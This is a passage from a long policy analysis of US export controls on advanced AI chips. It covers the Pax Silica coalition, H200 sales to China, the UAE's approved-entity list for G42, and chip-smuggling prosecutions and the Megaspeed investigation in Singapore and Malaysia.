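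There is a case for loose terms. A coalition with binding duties would have taken years to negotiate, and India or Qatar might never have joined it. Under AUKUS, which is stricter, Australia and the United Kingdom had to rewrite their export laws to satisfy Washington. The drawback of loose terms is that a country's status as a "trusted partner" is then little evidence of how it controls its technology.

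Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist whom Cytera quotes, made a sharper objection: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." He was referring to the US decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, with a 25 per cent fee on the exports, while American officials were asking partners to coordinate their export controls and investment screening. The H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, with more and faster memory.

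BIS set the terms in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse applications to send such chips to China or Macau. Now it would consider each case on its merits for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

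- American customers will not wait longer for their orders as a result;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the recipient will run strict know-your-customer checks against unauthorised remote access;
- an independent American laboratory will confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country.

If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could seek licences to export up to 500,000 to China. By comparison, the 2025 framework would have allocated Poland about 50,000 H100s over three years. The laboratory test prevents a more powerful chip from being exported as an H200, but it cannot show who will use the chips in China. The know-your-customer checks depend on the recipient, a company in the country that the controls are meant to restrain.

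Oddly, the rule also meant that a firm in Shanghai could have a better chance of a licence for a data centre at home than for one in a country friendlier to the United States. BIS still presumed refusal if a Chinese-owned company wanted the same chips in, say, Malaysia.

BIS argues that the conditions keep China's computing capabilities behind America's, and that selling chips supports American leadership in AI. It can also fairly point out that case-by-case review does not guarantee a licence. Washington is not breaking a promise to its partners, because the declaration does not oblige any signatory to refuse sales to China. But that defence concedes Cytera's point about vague commitments. It also weakens American diplomats' position when they ask the Dutch or Japanese governments to stop their companies from selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers.

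### China's objection and the American reply

The day after the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to drawing lines by ideology and forming exclusive groupings, according to Tseng's (2026) *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. The state newspaper Global Times responded much more harshly to the Panama project. Its editorial, *Issuing ‘digital passport’ in Panama*, described the platform as a tool of a "digital Monroe Doctrine" that would extend American controls from chip factories to shipping lanes. It also argued that the plan would fail because the United States cannot build an AI supply chain without other countries' minerals, factories and capital.

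American officials reply that the coalition is not aimed at anyone. At the launch the State Department called it a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune. The stated aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to put pressure on a country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither declaration names China, and members remain free to trade with it. In the same week as the signing, President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where officials planned to discuss how to warn each other about AI safety problems.

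The reply is accurate about the declarations but less convincing about the Panama project. The State Department's call for bids describes the platform as an alternative to the "insecure" logistics platform of "strategic competitors", apparently meaning LOGINK, a cargo-data service backed by the Chinese government. The department also wants supply routes that can replace those tied to such competitors. A company that depends on Chinese suppliers might reasonably expect slower passage than one that does not.

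Still, the worry about dependence has a real basis. Hindustan Times reports that China processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls. It has suspended later restrictions on other materials, but only until January 2027. Smaller members can face pressure from both sides. La Nación reports that China tightened its checks on Panamanian ships after the court ruling against the Hong Kong group's port concession.

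## The United Arab Emirates: approval company by company

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined Pax Silica in January 2026, but its access to advanced AI chips depended far more on the US government's view of one company, G42. The Abu Dhabi company develops AI and builds data centres, and its subsidiary Core42 rents out computing power. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In 2023 American officials worried that G42 would give China a way round US export controls. By July 2026 G42 could buy any number of advanced chips without a licence.

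### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 had used equipment from Huawei and owned a stake in ByteDance. In October 2023, BIS began requiring licenses for chip exports to the UAE and other countries because it saw a heightened risk of diversion to China, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. Three months later Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42.

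G42 got rid of its Huawei equipment and ByteDance shares in 2024, according to *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, the cryptocurrency site CoinGape's summary of a Bloomberg report. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The deal came with an intergovernmental assurance agreement, which contained binding security promises that the companies had worked out with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could enforce the promises by seeking financial penalties through arbitration in London. Washington was therefore relying partly on Microsoft to police a company in which Microsoft had just bought shares.

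The agreement led G42 to build what it calls a "regulated technology environment". In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, describes a physical part, which guards against diversion of the chips, and a "logical" part, which controls who can log in. Those are the right two risks to cover, but Al Kaissi, who called the system "the gold standard", runs one of the companies it is supposed to restrain.

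### The 2025 framework and the first chips

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. They planned a five-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt (law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

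The chips were slow to follow because exports to the UAE still needed licences. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, reports that G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let it buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts, or a tenth of the framework's first stage. Officials reportedly approved the sale only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) reports that they also attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would oversee.

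In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to go further, with cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, told a House committee that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" through which American officials could see whether anyone was misusing its clusters in the UAE. If it works, the system would provide much better evidence than a signed end-user statement. But G42 had announced only an intention, and Helberg described the scheme as voluntary.

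The first Nvidia chips had arrived in the UAE by May 2026, according to its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba. Two months later BIS stopped requiring licences for G42 altogether, so the company had held chips under the November approval only briefly.

### The list of approved recipients

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into column A:5 of the Country Groups. Companies in most A:5 countries can use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many sensitive goods, including some military items, satellites and equipment for nuclear power stations. In the UAE, the exception applies only if the ultimate consignee and every end user appear on a new list, supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. BIS uses the same list to decide who can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

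| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence | STA exception | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" licence applications | No | Not applicable |
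| All others, including state-owned corporations and government contractors | No | No | Not applicable |

The rule sets no cap on how many chips an approved recipient can buy, according to Eastland and King in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. The conditions cover only the ultimate consignee and the end users, so an unlisted trading house can order chips for G42 and an unlisted freight forwarder can carry them.

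The law firm Squire Patton Boggs concluded in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the list matters more than the country's new group. That is right for AI chips, since an unlisted cloud company in Dubai still needs a licence to receive them. The new group does matter for other goods. For instance, the firm noted that Emirati government bodies now appear eligible to receive cybersecurity items, including intrusion software, under another licence exception, although BIS did not highlight this. Unlike the 2025 framework, the July rule does not require any recipient to submit a plan to respect human rights.

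To get on the list, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five more days to tell the applicant. The Defense Department normally reviews licence applications, but the rule gives it no stated role here. BIS will assess each case against American national security and foreign policy interests, "including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record".

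BIS published no further test and no security conditions as detailed as those in its 2025 framework. A company with excellent security could therefore be refused on foreign-policy grounds it could not have anticipated. BIS expects the new arrangements to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. A single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so this figure is a poor measure of how much oversight BIS has given up.

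### BIS's reasons and the risk of diversion

BIS cited military help first. It wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE had worked with the United States for decades against Iran and its proxies, and had played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the 2026 war on Iran. It also cited the UAE's designation in September 2024 as a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India shared. This cooperation is, at best, indirect evidence about the risk of diversion. A government that depends on American protection has a strong reason not to let chips reach China, but that does not show how well its customs officers can spot a front company. The United States also depends on the UAE, because the war has made American bases in the region more important, and Washington may be reluctant to punish a host government over a shipment of servers.

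BIS also listed commercial reasons. The UAE is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS valued the UAE's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. These reasons do not show that a chip will stay where the exporter sent it. Heavy trade is, if anything, a reason for caution, and BIS itself mentioned the risk that smuggling networks would exploit the UAE's "highly connected multi-modal logistics network".

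The UAE's own export controls are the only reason that bears directly on diversion. BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in military goods and other sensitive items, and noted that it keeps an export control officer there who works with the Emirati authorities. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets the officer's presence and the cooperation with local authorities as BIS's answer to concerns about diversion. BIS published no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions that would let an outsider judge how well this works.

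The outside evidence is mixed. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the UAE belongs to none of the four main export-control regimes, which makes its place in A:5 unusual. In September 2025, ten months before the promotion, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added two parties in the UAE to the list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods. Only two of the 32 additions were in the UAE, compared with 23 in China, but they at least show that US officials were scrutinising parties there. Still, BIS did not apply anything like the AUKUS comparability test to the UAE.

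The rule sets no schedule of inspections for the listed companies and does not require them to report how many chips they hold. Exporters must keep records, and BIS warned that listing does not override the EAR's restrictions on particular users and uses. An American exporter still cannot knowingly supply a forbidden Chinese user through G42, and Morgan Lewis notes that knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability. But BIS no longer reviews an application before each sale, so it has fewer chances to notice problems.

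### What it means to "become U.S. companies"

G42 and Core42 will lose their approved status on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS acts. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply for approval through the ordinary process. BIS did not define the phrase. EnterpriseAM, a business news service covering the Middle East, reported that export-control specialists had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously.

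G42 could set up a company in Delaware, which would be cheap and leave its ownership unchanged. It could also move its headquarters to the United States, sell most of its shares to Americans, or put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. BIS used the term "U.S.-headquartered" to describe the eight American companies on the list, and it is unclear whether it meant the same thing here. BIS's explanation also does not quite match the list, where it added only a note that the authorisation will expire on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice". Read strictly, the note means that even an American-owned G42 would lose the authorisation on that date unless BIS issued a notice.

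Reports suggest that the two governments have discussed ownership. Just Security cites a reported promise by Emirati officials that most of G42's owners would be American investors. Five days after the rule came out, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. In September Bloomberg reported that G42 had held talks on selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

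If G42 sold a majority stake, it would lose one of its main selling points, "sovereign AI", which lets governments in the region run AI on G42's computers while keeping legal control of their data. That data would then be subject to the CLOUD Act. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the pitch. EnterpriseAM later reported that June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company.

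Observers also disagree about why Washington wanted the clause. It may be a checkpoint that lets officials look again if chips start leaking to China. It may be leverage in talks over the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, or reflect the administration's interest in taking stakes in strategic companies, as it did with Intel. Only the first explanation has much to do with diversion, and it fits the clause's wording badly. A useful review would check where the chips are and who has been using them, but BIS asked about the company's nationality. American ownership would give US authorities more power over G42's managers, but the engineers, buildings and customers would stay the same.

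### The critics and the defenders

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Trump and Biden administrations, wrote on X that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China". Like others in Washington, McGuire was worried about both smuggled and rented chips. McGuire also objected that exports on this scale would worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States, even if every exported chip stayed in Abu Dhabi.

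Just Security made a more specific objection. The Commerce Department had limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres through conditions in export licences, and those conditions no longer bind a company that does not need licences. Al Kaissi replied that G42 would keep its security system anyway, and that it "makes no sense" to think that the promotion would relax its standards. G42 may well keep it, since it has a great deal to lose. Under the licences, BIS could act against a breach as soon as the required reports revealed it. Now it has to find out some other way if the voluntary system fails. It could then take G42 off the list fairly quickly, because the arrangement is administrative and needs no vote in Congress.

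The most political criticism concerned MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. Warren called the new rule a "corrupt deal" and demanded testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler.

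ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, notes that the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced the decision. The rule also gives no reason for favouring MGX. BIS devoted one sentence to the fund and described neither its security nor its record. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* confirms that MGX is not an approved entity. There may be an innocent explanation, such as MGX's part in financing data centres, but BIS did not give one, so outsiders cannot test it against Warren's.

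Defenders of the rule mainly cited the UAE's loyalty to the United States. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, called the UAE "an exceptional ally" and said that countries supporting US values should stay within the American technology ecosystem. Ambassador Al Otaiba had said in May that the UAE was "all-in on American tech". Both have an obvious interest, since G42 has sought to buy Cerebras chips. Helberg had offered better evidence in February, when he told the House committee that the UAE had worked to address Washington's concerns about transactions involving China. He added that officials had similar concerns about most American partners, including Canada.

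### The November rule, and Saudi Arabia's Humain

When BIS replaced the 2025 framework in November 2026, it kept the UAE's arrangement. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved entities, according to Holland & Knight. Even American companies must be approved to use this exception, whereas in Singapore, which BIS names as a diversion risk, qualifying companies with American headquarters can generally receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

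The new rule also partly addresses Just Security's objection about remote access. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about 750 H100s, to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. BIS put this control in part 744 of the EAR, and it had said in July that a place on the Emirati list does not override that part. G42 and the eight American companies therefore appear to be covered.

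Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, is in a weaker position than G42. The Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for each in November 2025, but Humain still depends on a licence, which Park warns "may be ephemeral". Park points to the UAE's closer defence status and to BIS's officer there, which may make Emirati compliance "more legible to Washington". It is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Money does not explain the difference, since the Saudi crown prince pledged to invest $1 trillion in the United States in the same week as the chip approvals. Ties to China are a less certain explanation. G42 has dropped Huawei, whose cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but Emirati state funds still invest in China, and American officials have not said publicly that they prefer one country's record to the other's. Morgan Lewis expects BIS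 to use the Emirati rule as a template if it extends similar treatment to other Gulf states, so Humain may next seek a place on a similar list.

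## Chips diverted through partner countries: the court cases and Megaspeed

BIS promoted the United Arab Emirates without publishing any record of inspections or seizures there, so outsiders studying how chips leak through partner countries have to rely mostly on cases from elsewhere. Until November 2026 an American firm could send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. A smuggler supplying China needed little more than a company in one of those countries that would pose as the end user. Since early 2025 prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have brought several cases over this kind of deception. Most of their claims are still allegations, and only two of the people discussed here are known to have pleaded guilty.

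### Singapore: fraud against the suppliers

On 26 February 2025 Singapore police raided 22 sites after an anonymous tip-off, and the next day prosecutors charged three men, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The American manufacturers Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025) reported that prosecutors accused Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, who ran a cloud company called Aperia, of fraud involving about US$250 million, and Li Ming, who controlled another firm, of fraud involving about US$140 million.

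Between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia's managers allegedly lied to Dell, Supermicro and Asus by saying that one of the group's own companies would be the end user of the servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. By 13 November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). The newest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, helped run two firms that allegedly bought 917 of the servers from Aperia, and is due back in court in January 2027. Wei's lawyer has called the charges mistaken.

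Prosecutors charged the defendants with fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. They have to prove that the defendants lied to a supplier, so a conviction might not establish where the servers ended up. In March 2025 the law minister, K Shanmugam, said that officials did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

The number of servers that held advanced AI chips is also uncertain. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* (2026) puts the 917 servers at just over US$100 million, or about $110,000 each. The H100 servers in one of the American indictments cost about $280,000 each, so some of the Singapore servers probably had fewer or weaker chips.

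### The American prosecutions

The firmest facts come from the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty to smuggling, as did his company, Hao Global. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (2025) reports that between October 2024 and May 2025 they bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence, then sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China with shipping papers that misdescribed them. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that more than $50 million in wire transfers linked to China paid for the scheme. The earliest known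 intervention came in February 2025, when Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026 and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. He has been charged but not tried. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say Lui gave manufacturers false papers naming users in those two countries. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. The indictment alleges that soon afterwards one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

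The largest case involves an American server maker that prosecutors do not name but the press identifies as Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a buyer in Southeast Asia that placed orders at the defendants' direction and supplied false records naming itself as the end user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had them repackaged and sent to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

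Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (2026) reports that a Thai company bought the servers and that they went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving them.

The defendants also allegedly prepared for inspections by setting out non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. These replicas could fool an inspector who only counts machines. The defendants allegedly used them when the manufacturer audited its customer in August 2025, and used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates to December 2025. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. The indictment also accuses Sun of lying to the Commerce officer who came.

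Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not settle the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026. Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, denies knowing about the scheme and has cut ties with all three men.

### Megaspeed

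Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips, installs them in other companies' data centres and rents out the computing power. No prosecutor has charged it. Its filings show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion a year later, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Between June 2024 and February 2026, it reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*).

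Press coverage often conflates two allegations against Megaspeed. One is that it sent chips on to China, which would be diversion. The other is that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them remotely, which US rules mostly allowed until November 2026. If Alibaba was renting a particular chip in Malaysia, that chip was not in China, so evidence that Chinese companies used chips remotely suggests, if anything, that those chips were not smuggled.

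The evidence for remote use is better. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer and had lent it money through subsidiaries, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. YTL Power, which owns the site, called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

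Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that US officials found a discrepancy between the number of chips imported and the capacity of the data centres that Megaspeed had disclosed. This is the main public clue that chips may have been physically diverted, but the discrepancy could also be explained by chips in storage or in data centres that the company had not disclosed.

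Megaspeed denies any diversion. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips but did not say how many it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Yet Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The statement gives no reason for the listing.

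Trade records also show that an Nvidia circuit board arrived for Speedmatrix in November 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The board may have come from a reseller or an earlier order, but its arrival raises the question of how much a supplier's ban achieves when other firms also sell its chips.

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore's police and customs service opened a separate one in February 2025. Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS agents came to check on the company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive, was present, and Singapore impounded her passport. In February 2026 the police found insufficient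 evidence that Huang had made false declarations about the servers. They returned her passport but gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigations began.

Megaspeed became front-page news in autumn 2026 after reports that Alice Huang had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that some US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the spying claim groundless. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, citing CNN, reports that the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said investigators had reached no conclusion about it. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

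The affair bears on diversion because Nvidia had vouched for Megaspeed, and outsiders now have more reason to doubt that judgement. It is not evidence of where any chip went. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case. Nvidia's board is continuing an independent inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service targeted its chief executive. The board has also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

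On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and five other linked firms on the Entity List, so BIS will probably refuse licences to send them American goods. bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The listing is an administrative decision and does not establish guilt. It came 17 months after the on-site check and ten days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay.

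### Who found the cases

An informer started the Singapore fraud case. The Commerce Department says it spotted Megaspeed by monitoring the semiconductor trade for suspicious activity. In another American case, an undercover agent watched workers in New Jersey relabelling chips that prosecutors say were bound for China, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors in the Lui and Supermicro cases describe evidence from emails, bank records, encrypted messages and camera footage, but not what prompted the investigations.

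Journalists mostly came to these cases after investigators did, but their work still made a difference, because Commerce listed Megaspeed only after weeks of coverage and complaints from Congress. In the published accounts, neither false end-user statements nor customs checks in Singapore or Malaysia exposed the schemes. Licensing officers and customs checks also failed to uncover Toshiba Machine's lies in the 1980s.

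Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a report that in late 2024 Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. If the indictment is right, a member of Supermicro's board was helping one such customer deceive the company's compliance staff.

By November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling. This count is a better measure of enforcement than of smuggling, since it could rise because more chips are leaking or because more agents are investigating. Investigations also take time. Prosecutors charged Lui in 2026 over a business that was already receiving large payments in 2024, so smuggling that began in 2026 may not reach a court until 2028. The known cases left evidence that American investigators could reach, such as a US supplier's records, and schemes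 without such evidence are less likely to be counted.

### How many chips have been diverted

The dollar values in the cases allow a rough count of the chips involved. Servers like the 27 in the Lui indictment usually hold eight H100s each, so the price works out to about $35,000 a chip.

| Case | Value | Chips at about $35,000 each | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, chips that reached China | $50 million | 1,400 | Prosecutors' estimate, after a guilty plea |
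| Lui | $300 million | 8,500 | Allegation |
| Supermicro servers, spring 2025 | $510 million | 14,500 | Allegation, though one defendant has pleaded guilty |
| All orders by the same buyer, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion | 71,000 | Purchases; prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of the servers went to China, but give no total |

The first three rows add up to about 24,000 chips. The true number is probably somewhat lower because the Supermicro case includes newer and more expensive chips.

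Estimates of the whole trade are much higher. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS had to rely largely on public reports of sellers and deals, so its estimate depended on how much trade it assumed the reports had missed. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published that October, cited experts who put the number at "perhaps hundreds of thousands", without saying over what period. That is too vague to confirm or narrow the CNAS range.

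Such ranges are wide because nobody knows what share of diverted chips investigators have found, and that share cannot be estimated from the cases alone. The 24,000 chips in the cases imply a total of about 48,000 if investigators have found half of all diverted chips, and 240,000 if they have found a tenth.

The definition of smuggling matters almost as much. At the same price, Megaspeed's reported purchases would come to about 135,000 chips, nearly as many as the CNAS median for 2024. None of them counts as smuggled if they are in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres, even if Alibaba uses most of them, but if they are in China, Megaspeed alone would be a bigger case than all the American prosecutions combined.

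A better method would be to compare the number of chips that entered a country with the number in its data centres. The officials who noticed Megaspeed's mismatch did something similar. The comparison requires reliable records of both numbers, which Malaysia is only now starting to collect.

### What Singapore and Malaysia say

Singapore's main defence is that it can see only part of the supply chain. Shanmugam told reporters in 2025 that the country had the laws it needed but no single government could police an international chain of sales (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). The supplier's records are in the United States, and once the servers cross the border, their movements are a matter for Malaysia.

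The Megaspeed case partly supports this argument. Singapore's home affairs ministry says Supermicro offered only "limited cooperation". The ministry also says it has asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025 and received little. By Singapore's account, the United States was slow to give Singapore the evidence it needed while pressing Asian governments to stop diversion.

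The defence is weaker on the law itself. Singapore enforces only export controls agreed by several countries, so its cases depend on the smuggler having lied there. A firm that bought servers without making false promises and sent them to China might break American law without breaking Singapore's.

Malaysia takes the same view of other countries' unilateral controls, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. Its statements about Megaspeed have been hard to follow. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, according to bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs whether the company's chips had left the country. The home minister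 then disclosed that police had been investigating chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, but did not say whether Speedmatrix was a target.

Johari also said on 12 November that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Six days later he said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of re-exports that broke US rules, adding, "We cannot simply accuse" (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Both statements could be true if the chips left before the permit rule or went somewhere lawful. But if the email in the Lui indictment is genuine, someone involved in a shipment to China had told at least one Malaysian official about it directly.

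The permit rule also has a gap, because companies do not need a permit to bring AI chips into Malaysia. Without a record of arrivals, customs officers cannot easily tell when chips have left. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their operators, their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the government expects to introduce its data centre bill in Parliament in 2027. In the meantime, it is advising operators not to host companies on the US Entity List.

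The disclosures may be less informative than they sound. Many Malaysian data centres supply only space, power and cooling to tenants who own the servers, so the operator may not know who is using the chips. In November the trade ministry had no details of the operators' customers in China. Electricity use gives only a rough idea of how many chips are running. Johari has not said whether operators will have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials will visit to check.

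## The November 2026 rule: diversion-risk countries and rented computing power

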